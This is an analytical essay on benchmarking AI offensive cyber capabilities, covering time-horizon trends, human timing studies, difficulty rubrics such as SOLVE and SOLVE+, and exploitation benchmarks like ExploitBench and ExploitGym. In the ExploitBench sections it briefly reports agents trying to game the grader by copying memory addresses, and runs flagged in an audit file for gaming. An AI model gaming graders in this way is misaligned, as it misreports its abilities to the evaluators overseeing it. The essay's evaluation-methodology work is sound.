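In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

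Part of the problem is that the suite is too easy for these models. The longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. When a model fails almost no tasks, the data don't show where its success rate starts to fall, so the upper error bars on its horizon are huge. If Mythos Preview could solve only 80% of all tasks of eight hours or more, it would still have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving six picked at random. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons. A suite needs a good number of tasks that the model fails, and for current models those would have to be much longer.

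AISI also has few human timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. If experts' time estimates are 50% too high for every task, all horizons rise by 50% and the doubling time stays the same. If experts overestimate long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, progress looks faster than it is. For instance, if every real doubling of working time appears as 1.25 doublings in the estimates, a reported doubling time of 4.7 months should be 5.9 months. An evaluator can test for this by fitting the curve once to all the tasks and once to only those that people were timed on.

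METR's software tasks provide some outside support for the pace. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results over roughly the same period, or four months with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks and human timings, so a shared error in the times is less likely. The agreement doesn't support any particular horizon in minutes, because a suite can show the correct trend even if all its times are too long or too short by the same factor.

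### Timing security professionals

Two studies of hacking tasks show how much human completion times can matter. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks, from one-second terminal commands to competition challenges lasting hours, and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus Research, a group Peters later helped set up, ran a larger study with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

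| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 | AISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Largely estimates | Ten professionals took part | Over a third measured |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Token limit per task | Not comparable | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Example horizon | 6 minutes | About 3 hours | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Recent doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months, before Mythos Preview |

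The doubling times are similar, but the horizons differ widely. The first two studies are about eight months apart. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 16 minutes over that period, and the new figure is over ten times that. Models may have improved faster than the trend, but most of the gap probably comes from changes in method.

The human times are a likely cause of the large gap between Peters's horizons and METR's, which were much higher. Peters relied mainly on Cybench's first solve times to estimate how long other challenges take. A reader objected that these are the times of the fastest group, and that an ordinary expert would take longer. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for the gap. He also lists the human time estimates and the use of a single attempt per task among the study's limitations in *extending cyber task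 horizons* (2025).

Using ten professionals is a clear improvement, but they can't have timed every task thoroughly. METR aims for four attempts at each task, which for 291 tasks would mean about 116 attempts per person, many of them taking hours. Some of the times must rest on judgement or on very few attempts. The study's data are public, and anyone relying on its horizons should check which tasks people completed while being timed.

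Measured times also depend on who does which task. Lyptus Research's call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. Matching is sensible if the aim is to measure how long a suitable specialist takes. It gives shorter times than assigning tasks at random among security staff, so a study should state which method it used.

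A model's token budget can change its horizon as much as the human times can. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two to ten million tokens, its horizon went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate the study found. The difficulty of the tasks did not change, so the horizon measures a model with a given budget.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) chose realism over a large number of tasks and tested professionals and AI agents on an organisation's live network. Each person had up to ten hours of active work within four days, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The network's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The researchers say the sample was too small for statistical tests. A professional may find a flaw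 on the sixth day that nobody found in ten hours, so a pass rate from this design applies only to the ten-hour limit.

### How many people to time

People work at such different speeds that timing a few of them gives only a rough estimate. Suppose again that specialists' times have a standard deviation of one doubling on a log scale. The geometric mean of four successful attempts then has a 95% margin of about one doubling either way, so a task timed at two hours could have a true typical time from one to four hours. With 16 people, the margin is about half a doubling, or 1.4 to 2.8 hours. Four people may be enough to place tasks on a scale that runs from minutes to days, but not to rank two browser exploits that both took about a week.

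Estimating a pass rate precisely takes many participants. If 3 out of 10 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If 30 out of 100 succeed, it runs from 21% to 40%. Few studies can recruit 100 professionals for each task, so researchers use platforms and competitions, where they have less control.

Most of the budget is best spent on the long tasks, because they determine the horizons of the strongest models and experts' guesses about them are the hardest to check. Timing five people on each of AISI's six longest tasks would take at least 240 hours of expert work if everyone needed the full time. For targets such as V8, suitable people may be harder to find than money, because few can do the work and some of them will already know the flaw. An evaluator who finds only two suitable specialists should publish both times, describe each person's experience with the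 target, and leave out the average.

Participants should get the same information, tools, goal and defences as the agent, and the evaluator should decide beforehand whether participants may use AI assistants. The published data should list each attempt separately, with its outcome, active time, computing time and time limit, and mark which times are estimates. Readers can then recalculate a task's difficulty under their own assumptions, such as by counting failed attempts.

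## Rating difficulty with an expert rubric

Few benchmark teams can afford to time enough people on every task, so many ask experts to judge the difficulty instead. The expert studies the challenge and its intended solution, then uses written guidelines (a rubric) to give it a label, points or a set of scores. This costs far less than a competition and works for challenges that nobody has tried yet. But the result depends on who the expert is and which other challenges they have in mind.

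### Points and plain labels

NYU CTF Bench takes its challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition run by New York University. According to Irregular, the challenge authors gave each one between 1 and 500 points for difficulty. These forecasts give a rough order, but there is no reason to think that a 500-point challenge is five times as hard as a 100-point one. Other competitions base points on results instead. At DownUnderCTF, an Australian competition, a challenge's points depend only on how many teams solved it.

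The points now matter little for the leading models, which solve nearly all of NYU CTF Bench. GPT-4's solve rate was in single digits.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind graded a set of 50 new challenges by difficulty. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes four grades, which the team assigned by expert judgement, using the difficulty levels of public tasks as a guide. The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which could run up to 30 commands per attempt.

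| Grade | What the task requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw that isn't well hidden; suits people with limited experience | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several kinds of insight and a non-trivial implementation; can challenge experienced people | 0 of 12 |

These results are far out of date as a measure of AI ability, but they still provide a test of the grades. Easy tasks were clearly easier for the model than Medium ones. There is less evidence that Hard tasks were harder than Medium ones, because a model that solves 4 in 28 has about a 16% chance of solving none of 12. The paper's list of solved tasks also includes a Hard one, with a success rate of 10%, so the zero may be a mistake. (A minimum success rate can't explain the mismatch, since the list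 includes a Medium task at 5%.)

In four tasks on the list, the model has to find a piece of text in a large file system without setting off a detector. The experts rated the task Easy when the model was told how a simple detector worked, and Medium when it wasn't. The model succeeded in 50% of attempts with that information and 5% without it. When the detector was the security software Wazuh, the ratings were Medium with the information and Hard without it, but the model succeeded in 10% of attempts either way. Withholding the information therefore raised the rating by one level for both detectors, but lowered the model's success rate only for the simple one.

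The most reliably solved task on the list, at 66%, was rated Medium and involved a known flaw in a small web server. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model often failed on long sequences of commands because it made simple mistakes, such as using options that don't exist. People rarely fail for this reason, so experts may not think of it when they grade a task.

### The same words on different scales

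"Hard" means different things in different benchmarks. *PentestAgent* (2024), which tests an agent on known vulnerabilities, bases its difficulty labels on the CVSS exploitability subscore. Flaws above 3.0 are easy, those between 2.0 and 3.0 are medium, and the rest are hard. By this rule, Copy Fail would be hard, with a subscore of 1.83, even though it has many public exploits. The Chrome flaw CVE-2024-0519 would be only medium, with 2.84.

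Google DeepMind defines Hard in terms of insight and implementation, while CVE-Bench's companion set counts the requests an attack needs. Converting between the three definitions would require rating the same challenges under all of them. Even two authors who use the same definition may have different solvers in mind, since a challenge that is hard for students may be routine for a professional.

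Difficulty labels can also be a poor guide to what an AI agent will find hard. *Mako* (2026) reports that its agent took a median of only two turns to solve tasks in the hardest of three tiers, fewer than in either of the easier tiers. The paper's explanation is that effort depends on whether the agent has a suitable tool. But a single turn could include logging in, finding the flaw and trying many inputs, so the number of turns is a poor measure of the work involved.

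Written definitions for each level are better than bare labels. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* separately rates how hard a flaw is to detect and how hard it is to attack. For detection, a flaw gets a 2 if a scanner can find it, a 3 if finding it takes a trivial manual search, and a 4 if it takes public hacking tools or a more serious search.

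The rubric has two problems as a measure of exploit difficulty. Running someone else's exploit and writing a non-trivial one by hand can both count as a 4 for attack. The attack rating also can't be lower than the detection rating, so a flaw that is very hard to find but trivial to exploit still gets a high attack rating. An evaluator who tells the agent where the flaw is needs an exploit rating that doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find.

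### How SOLVE builds a score

Irregular designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make expert ratings comparable across sources. It is meant to let evaluators report, for example, that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7, without paying people to attempt each one. The published version is 0.5. SOLVE rates a complete challenge, including its target, goal, defences and hints, because a CVE alone doesn't specify a task.

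The rater gives sub-scores in four components.

| Component | What the rater considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is, how many types of mistake it involves, and whether it lies in one function or in the interaction of several programs |
| Exploit development | How complicated the central part of the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much supporting code it takes to deliver it |
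| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge it takes, for example of cryptography, beyond general hacking skill |

Each component has a formula that turns its sub-scores into a score from 0 to 10. Irregular sets out these formulas in a separate specification and provides a calculator. A final formula combines the four component scores using a "smooth maximum", so the total is close to the highest of them.

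Irregular describes the combining rule as the same one it uses in SOLVE+, a later system for whole operations. The published SOLVE+ formula for combining $n$ scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is

$$\text{Total} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

The subtraction removes the contribution of any score of zero, since $e^0 = 1$. SOLVE's own version must differ slightly at the top of the scale, because the maximum SOLVE score is 10 and this formula gives 11.4 for four tens.

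Suppose a challenge consists of a 300-line web shop with a SQL injection in its search box. The solver has the source code and must read one secret from the database. A rater might give it 2.0 for code analysis, 2.5 for discovery, 1.5 for exploit development and 0.5 for expert knowledge. (These scores are invented.) The total is then

$$\ln(e^{2.0} + e^{2.5} + e^{1.5} + e^{0.5} - 3) = \ln(22.7) \approx 3.1$$

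If the designers add a filter that makes the exploit much harder to write, and the rater raises exploit development to 6.0, the total becomes 6.0. An average would be only 2.8, because the three easy components would lower it. The solver has to get past every obstacle, so a total close to the hardest component's score makes more sense.

Irregular divides the scale into bands at the same points as CVSS does for severity.

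| SOLVE score | Band | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top skills |

The web shop is therefore Easy without the filter and Medium with it. SOLVE and CVSS share cutoffs, which can be confusing because a 9 in CVSS means severe damage and usually an easy attack, while a 9 in SOLVE means very few people could solve the challenge.

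The combining rule has a drawback for benchmarks that test agents with different amounts of information. If a browser challenge scores 9.0 for exploit development, 8.0 for discovery and zero for the rest, its total is 9.3. Telling the agent exactly where the flaw is might reduce discovery to zero, but the total would fall only to 9.0. An agent could fail every time without the hint and sometimes succeed with it, and the reason would be clear from the component scores but hardly from the totals.

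SOLVE 0.5 also covers only challenges in which the solver has the code. This rules out tasks like CVE-Bench's, where the agent attacks a running application without the code, at least until Irregular publishes the version it plans for such cases. The rater also has to know the flaws and the intended solution thoroughly, so rating a set as large as ExploitGym's 898 tasks would take a lot of time.

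### Sixteen challenges from one competition

Irregular tested SOLVE on challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It chose 16 challenges that were available from the start of the competition and covered four categories and a wide range of difficulty. It gave each a SOLVE score, then compared the scores with the challenge authors' difficulty labels (from Beginner to Hard), the number of teams that solved each challenge and the first solve times.

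The measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The intervals in the table are rough and treat the 16 challenges as a random sample.

| SOLVE score compared with | $R^2$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty stated by the authors | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Number of teams that solved it (log scale) | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| First solve time (log scale) | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

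A prediction that reaches an $R^2$ of 0.83 without anyone attempting the challenge is useful, because first solve times are noisy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Even the two competition statistics have an $R^2$ of only 0.88 with each other.

But the 16 challenges weren't a random sample, and their wide range of difficulty makes a high $R^2$ easier to get, just as CVE-Bench's narrow range of severity makes a low one likely. Evaluators of the strongest models mostly need to rank challenges as similar as two browser exploits, which is harder than telling a beginner's exercise from a challenge that no team solved.

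The raters also worked for Irregular, the company that designed SOLVE. The competition's statistics and the authors' labels were public, and Irregular doesn't mention any steps to keep raters from seeing them before scoring. Even an honest rater might score a challenge higher after learning that no team had solved it.

According to Irregular, SOLVE predicted how the teams did about as well as the authors' own labels. So within one competition, the rubric's main advantage is that it shows what makes a challenge difficult. SOLVE is supposed to do better than labels when challenges come from different sources, but a study of a single competition can't test that.

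The study also doesn't test the bands. If raters scored every challenge two points too high, $R^2$ would be the same, but a challenge that suits a newcomer could be placed in the Medium band. To check the bands, researchers would have to give challenges to newcomers, experienced researchers and experts and count how many in each group succeed.

The biggest gap is that Irregular reports no figures on agreement between raters, although it acknowledges that experts may score the same challenge differently. Some disagreements matter much more than others because of how the scores are combined. In the web shop with the filter, a second rater who gave exploit development a 7.0 instead of a 6.0 would raise the total from 6.0 to 7.0 and move the challenge from Medium to Hard. A one-point disagreement about code analysis would change the total by less than 0.1.

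Some of the formulas also need work. Irregular identifies three of the 16 challenges as clear outliers and says that the code readability score has too little effect. Reverse-engineering challenges, which may have no vulnerability to find, got a zero for discovery, and this sometimes produced odd results. If Irregular adjusts the formulas to fit these challenges, it will have to test the new formulas on different challenges. Irregular also doesn't report testing SOLVE's formula against its experts' overall impressions, which NIST did for CVSS.

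### SOLVE+ and whole operations

Irregular introduced SOLVE+ in 2026 because leading models were solving most tasks in benchmarks that test one skill at a time. A real attacker may also have to gather information about a target, deceive people, avoid detection and keep a plan going for weeks. SOLVE+ adds four capabilities to vulnerability research and exploit development:

- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
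- operational security, which means staying hidden
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning and orchestration.

It leaves out physical access and general programming, which other benchmarks cover.

The evaluator divides an operation into steps and scores the capabilities each step needs. The rubric splits six capabilities into 21 sub-capabilities, each with a reference table of examples. For breadth of reconnaissance, a 0 means the solver receives the exact address and service to attack, and a 1 means a single scan of a known address. A 5 might mean combining public information with findings from inside the network. A 10 means the target is actively hiding and the solver has to discover many hidden layers. A predefined weighted average of the sub-capability scores gives the score for each capability.

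The formula above combines the capabilities within a step. If a step has 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security, its score is

$$\ln(e^{3.0} + e^{1.9} - 1) = \ln(25.8) \approx 3.2$$

If both capabilities score 3.0, the result is

$$\ln(e^{3.0} + e^{3.0} - 1) = \ln(39.2) \approx 3.7$$

Having to stay hidden therefore adds 0.2 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The formula reflects Irregular's view that difficulty rises roughly exponentially with the score, so the harder task largely determines the combined score unless the other is nearly as hard. The worked examples don't test this assumption about how difficulties combine.

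The same formula combines the steps into a score for the whole operation. The evaluator then adds a fifth of the planning score, so planning can add at most two points. Irregular calls this limit its current best estimate. Very difficult operations can score above 10.

Irregular's main example is a ten-step operation that MITRE built from the publicly reported methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, scores 3.4, so every step is Easy. The whole operation scores 5.4, which is Medium. Planning contributes 0.84 of the two-point difference, and the rest comes from adding up the ten steps. A reader who saw only the overall score might assume that the operation includes at least one task for an experienced researcher.

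The total also depends on how the evaluator divides the operation. Ten steps of 3.0 come to 5.3 before planning, while five steps of 3.0 come to 4.6. If the ten steps are merged into five, each merged step should score about 3.7 to keep the total the same. A rater working from written guidelines may not give that score, so raters should agree on the steps before scoring them.

When Irregular first described SOLVE, it wanted the score to apply equally to people and AI systems. SOLVE+ explicitly measures difficulty for people. Irregular suggests that the score can therefore show how much a model helps its user, because a model that completes an expert-level step gives the user expert-level ability. This works only if the model succeeds reliably and the score accurately measures difficulty for people, which again requires testing the bands.

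Irregular reports that "leading frontier AI labs" have used SOLVE over the past 18 months, but doesn't name them. The company also rates the difficulty of evaluations it builds, including CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step operations, so it has an interest in its challenges looking demanding and in others adopting its scale. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to have outsiders rate some of the same challenges.

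### Producing a rating that others can check

The evaluator should finish the ratings before testing any model, as Irregular does, and record the date. A rater who knows that a model solved a challenge in two minutes will find it hard to keep thinking of the challenge as difficult. If raters lower their ratings after each new model, the benchmark will seem to show that AI systems can do only easy tasks.

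Before rating begins, the evaluator prepares the same file for every rater. It contains the full task specification, the intended solution and everything the agent will receive.

The file should also include reference challenges with agreed scores. Irregular notes that raters mostly judge by comparison, giving one exploit a higher score because it is more complicated than another. If each rater compares with different challenges from memory, they will score on different scales. Two or three references per band are a sensible minimum, preferably ones with published solve counts or working times. A second benchmark that uses the same references can then be compared with the first.

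As with CVSS scores, at least two people who didn't write the challenges should then rate them independently. Irregular requires a peer review of its scores before it launches a new multi-step evaluation. This catches mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the original score is likely to give a similar one, so a review can't show how closely two experts would agree if they worked independently.

The evaluator should publish both raters' sub-scores, the totals and the version of the formula. The most useful summary of agreement is the typical difference between the raters' scores on each challenge's hardest component, and the number of challenges they put in different bands. If they disagree on the band for 12 of 40 challenges, the evaluator needs to recheck a claim that a model solves "most Hard tasks" using each rater's scores separately.

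Even two careful raters can misjudge a challenge, because they rate the intended solution and an agent may find an easier one, as happened with the payroll system in CVE-Bench. When an agent quickly solves a challenge with a high difficulty rating, or solves it more often than challenges with much lower ratings, the evaluator should read the logs. If the agent took a shortcut that the rules allow, the evaluator should rate that route and publish the new score next to the original. If the agent followed the intended solution, the evaluator should keep the original score, since the challenge may still be hard for people.

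## Grading exploitation by stage and by defences

Experts may rate a task's difficulty without ever having attempted it. Evaluators can also measure difficulty by recording how far an agent gets before it stops, or by turning on the target's defences and checking whether the agent still succeeds. Both methods need a grader that can distinguish a crash from an exploit, but several well-known benchmarks only test for a crash.

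### Why a crash is not an exploit

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. At the level used for its leaderboard, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and it succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the program. SEC-bench has a similar test, in which the input must trigger a sanitizer, a tool built into a test copy of the program to report memory errors. The sanitizer usually stops the program at the first error.

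Both benchmarks ask only for a triggering input. An exploit needs the program to keep running after the error, in a state the attacker controls. A test copy built with a sanitizer stops at the error, so ExploitGym had to rebuild programs without the sanitizer before agents could try to exploit them.

Some exploitable flaws rarely cause a crash. V8, for example, includes a compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Lee and Brumley found that agents rarely triggered crashes with flaws in this compiler, because these flaws usually make it generate incorrect code, which neither a sanitizer nor a comparison of crashes detects. A benchmark that requires a crash will tend to exclude these flaws or record them as failures.

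Crash-based scores also no longer distinguish the leading models well. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Yet in ExploitBench's main runs, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 fully exploited none. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions people who doubt that Mythos Preview was a big leap because GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Where those benchmarks count crashes, a tie suggests that the models are similarly good at finding and triggering flaws, but it is weak evidence that they are equally good at exploiting them.

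CyberGym's criterion suits research on discovering vulnerabilities, although crash counts also overstate how many are found. When an agent using GPT-5 searched 431 projects without any vulnerability descriptions, it produced 56 crashes, which yielded 22 confirmed new vulnerabilities.

### Sixteen flags in five tiers

ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, called flags, grouped into five tiers. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says V8 was a suitable target because its layered defences are representative of hard, valuable software. Lee and Brumley left all of V8's defences on and gave each model three runs per flaw. For each tier, the table shows the number of flaws on which at least one run reached it.

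| Tier | What the agent has to show | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It runs the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | It triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | It controls memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | It gets information about memory outside the sandbox, or control of it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
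| 1 | It redirects the program or runs its own code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5's single flaw in Tier 1 is one on which it redirected the program but didn't run code of its own.

The grading uses no AI judge. For Tier 5, the grader records which lines of V8 the agent's script executed. For Tier 4, it runs the script on the vulnerable and fixed versions and compares the results. For Tiers 3 and 2, the exploit must demonstrate control, for instance by reading back a random number that the grader has just hidden in memory. To show that its code runs, the exploit must give part of the program a new random name, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

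The grader repeats these tests three times with different memory layouts, and the exploit must pass every time. This stops an agent from passing by copying an address from one run into its answer. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that had tried something of this kind, and none received credit. The rule also penalises unreliable exploits. An exploit that works 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing all three rounds, although the agent can submit it again.

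### Where the models stopped

Of the eight publicly released models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 triggered some of the flaws but seldom or never gained control of memory. The other four often gained control inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on two flaws. GPT-5.5 fully exploited only one flaw inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This was CVE-2024-2887, which Mythos Preview had fully exploited in all three of its main runs.

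The sandbox was the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview as well, though the model got past it much more often. By Lee and Brumley's counts, the model reached Tier 3 on 35 flaws and Tier 2 on 21, a rate of 60%. They write that Mythos Preview meets no such barrier and moves from Tier 3 to Tier 2 with a probability of about 1, but they calculate this only for the 21 flaws on which it reached Tier 2 or higher, where the probability has to be 1.

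They also doubt that more turns would have helped the public models, because stalled runs ended with very different amounts of budget left. This is reasonable evidence, but their other argument, that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, doesn't match their data. On average, Mythos Preview first reached Tier 5 after 63 turns, Tier 3 after 139 and Tier 2 after 206. If crossing the sandbox takes 206 turns on average, a limit of 300 probably stopped some runs that would otherwise have crossed it.

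Chance also affects the results, so three failed runs are not enough to conclude that a model cannot exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview reached Tier 2 in 41 of its 123 main runs (33%), but with three runs per flaw, it reached that tier at least once on 51% of the flaws. Lee and Brumley also tested the models with coaching, in which the test program prompts an agent to keep going or wrap up. With coaching, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across both set-ups, so it succeeded on 13 in both, five only without coaching and three only with it.

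Coaching affected other models more. With it, GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because failed connections to the model ended more of its runs early. The flaws were the same, so the tier a model reaches also depends on how the evaluator runs it.

### Which flaws let models get further

How far the public models got depended heavily on the type of flaw. They got furthest on type-confusion flaws in WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In a type confusion, the program treats one kind of data as another. Lee and Brumley suggest that these flaws are easier because the relevant code is all in one place and the path from the flaw to control of memory is short and well documented. No public model gained control of memory through a compiler flaw, which requires the agent to work out how several rounds of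 optimisation interact and when they happen.

The paper adds that the type of flaw largely stops mattering once a model is strong enough. Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits include six for WebAssembly type confusions and three for flaws in the compiler family. The other nine are in a group labelled historical, which doesn't indicate their type. Testing the claim would require sorting those nine by type, then dividing each type's total exploits by the number of flaws of that type in the benchmark. Without that, the 18 exploits show that a strong model can exploit several types of flaw, but not that it finds them equally hard to exploit.

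The evidence on the public models is more useful for measuring difficulty. The type here is much narrower than a CWE category, and it comes with a reason why one flaw should be harder than another. A designer could use it to put V8 flaws in a rough order before testing any model, then check the order against the results. (The paper dates all 41 flaws to 2024 or later, but one whose exploit Lee analysed, CVE-2023-6702, has an earlier number, so anyone comparing dates with a training cutoff should look up each flaw.)

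### What a leaderboard percentage means

ExploitBench's leaderboard ranks models by mean capability, which Epoch AI describes as the average fraction of flags an agent achieves. This is different from the percentage of flaws exploited. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw, a model that collects the nine flags in Tiers 5 to 3 each time scores 56% without leaving the sandbox. A model could reach 87.5% without ever redirecting the program.

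On 18 May 2026, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard listed Mythos Preview at 9.90 and 9.55 flags out of 16 in its two set-ups, or 62% and 60%. By June, the leaderboard in their *Real exploitation is a ladder* listed the same model at 69% and 68%, and GPT-5.5 with Codex at 41%. Since the model was the same, the scoring probably changed. The later figures may leave out flags that don't apply to a particular flaw, which would fit if about 14 of the 16 apply on average.

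Claude Fable 5's self-reported 78%, the latest score, is ambiguous. LLM Stats describes the score on Lee and Brumley's benchmark as the share of challenges in which the model "captures the target", which would mean 32 of the 41 flaws. If it is instead the mean capability, the measure used on the official leaderboard, the number of working exploits could be much lower. The Tier 1 count would give the number of full exploits.

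The tiers are easy to mix up. Bugcrowd reported that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on around 50% of the flaws, but the paper reports that it did so on two. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws with Codex and 22 with coaching, which is much closer to half. Bugcrowd also credits GPT-5.5 with two full exploits, while the paper reports one. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week after the paper's date, also give two for a model with its own tool, so the leaderboard had probably been updated since the paper.

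Evaluators should also record which version of the tasks they used. A package of Lee and Brumley's tasks for Inspect, a widely used evaluation program, has a hardened set of images named v8-r2 and an optional mode that imitates the original set-up. The published ExploitBench data include runs in which the model gamed the grader. An audit file identifies these runs, and anyone recalculating scores from the transcripts should check it first.

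### ExploitGym's gradient in counts and in rates

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks fall into three groups:

- 520 in userspace programs, meaning ordinary software outside the operating system's core. They come from CyberGym and from OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.
- 185 in V8. They come from people's bug reports and from ClusterFuzz, Google's system for finding crashes automatically.
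- 193 in the Linux kernel. They come from Google's KernelCTF programme and from syzbot, which tests the kernel automatically.

Starting from an input that triggers the flaw, the agent has two hours and one attempt to run code where it shouldn't be able to, and to use that to read a secret. Most of the defences are off by default. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. (Besides the tasks that it solved alone or shared with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview's 157 include ten that only weaker models also solved.)

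ExploitGym describes a pronounced gradient in difficulty, with userspace tasks the easiest, V8 substantially harder and the kernel hardest. The success counts fit that order, but they are not directly comparable because there are nearly three times as many userspace tasks as V8 tasks. ExploitGym also reports re-runs of each model's successes with the defences on, and the lower rows give those results as a share of all tasks in the group.

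| | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 (4.8%) | 17 (9.2%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 (1.9%) | 3 (1.6%) | 8 (4.1%) |

The gap between userspace and V8 disappears for both models when measured in success rates. It is small even for the four weakest models (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1), which together succeeded in 1.4% of their userspace attempts and 0.9% of their V8 attempts.

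These results don't support one order of difficulty for all models. The kernel was clearly harder for Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.5, the difference between the kernel and V8 could be chance, and with the defences on, GPT-5.5 solved a larger share of the kernel tasks than of any other group. There is still good reason to expect kernel exploits to be hard, because other programs disturb the kernel's memory while the agent works, many flaws depend on timing, and the agent learns very little from a failed attempt.

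### What turning the defences on measures

Turning on a defence changes only one part of the task, so it shows what makes an exploit hard much more clearly than comparing a kernel flaw with a browser flaw, which differ in many ways. ExploitGym can randomise memory addresses in userspace programs, V8 and the kernel. It can also add a check for corrupted memory in userspace programs, turn on the sandbox in V8, and block a kernel feature that exposes more code to attackers.

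With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 successes (29%) and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120 (18%). Across all the models, ExploitGym reports 37 successes on userspace tasks, 20 on V8 tasks and 12 on kernel tasks. A task that two models solved counts twice.

The drop from 157 to 45 somewhat overstates the effect of the defences, because agents sometimes succeed by luck and some would have failed a second attempt even with the defences still off. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically managed a full exploit in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit at all. If the same rate held here, a repeat without the defences would have given about 105 successes, and the defences would have removed 57% of them instead of 71%. An evaluator can measure this rate directly by repeating some of the successful tasks without changing anything.

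Re-running only the successes also leaves out tasks that the agent failed by chance the first time. The best design is to run every task several times in both conditions. If that costs too much, a random sample of tasks is better than a sample of successes.

ExploitBench measures the effect of the sandbox without a second run, because Tier 3 means control of memory inside the sandbox. Lee and Brumley regard Tier 3 as roughly equivalent to an ExploitGym success with the defences off, though control of memory isn't yet a finished exploit and ExploitGym also turns off address randomisation. This rough match still allows a comparison of how many flaws each model could exploit once it faced the defences.

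| | ExploitBench: Tier 3, then Tier 1 | ExploitGym V8 tasks: defences off, then on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35, then 18 (51% kept) | 38, then 17 (45% kept) |
| GPT-5.5 | 13, then 1 (8% kept) | 27, then 3 (11% kept) |

The numbers are small, but results from two benchmarks with different tasks and graders agree surprisingly well. V8's defences stopped about half of Mythos Preview's attacks and about nine in ten of GPT-5.5's. How much harder the sandbox makes exploitation therefore depends on the model, because the same defence stops a far larger share of a weaker model's attacks.

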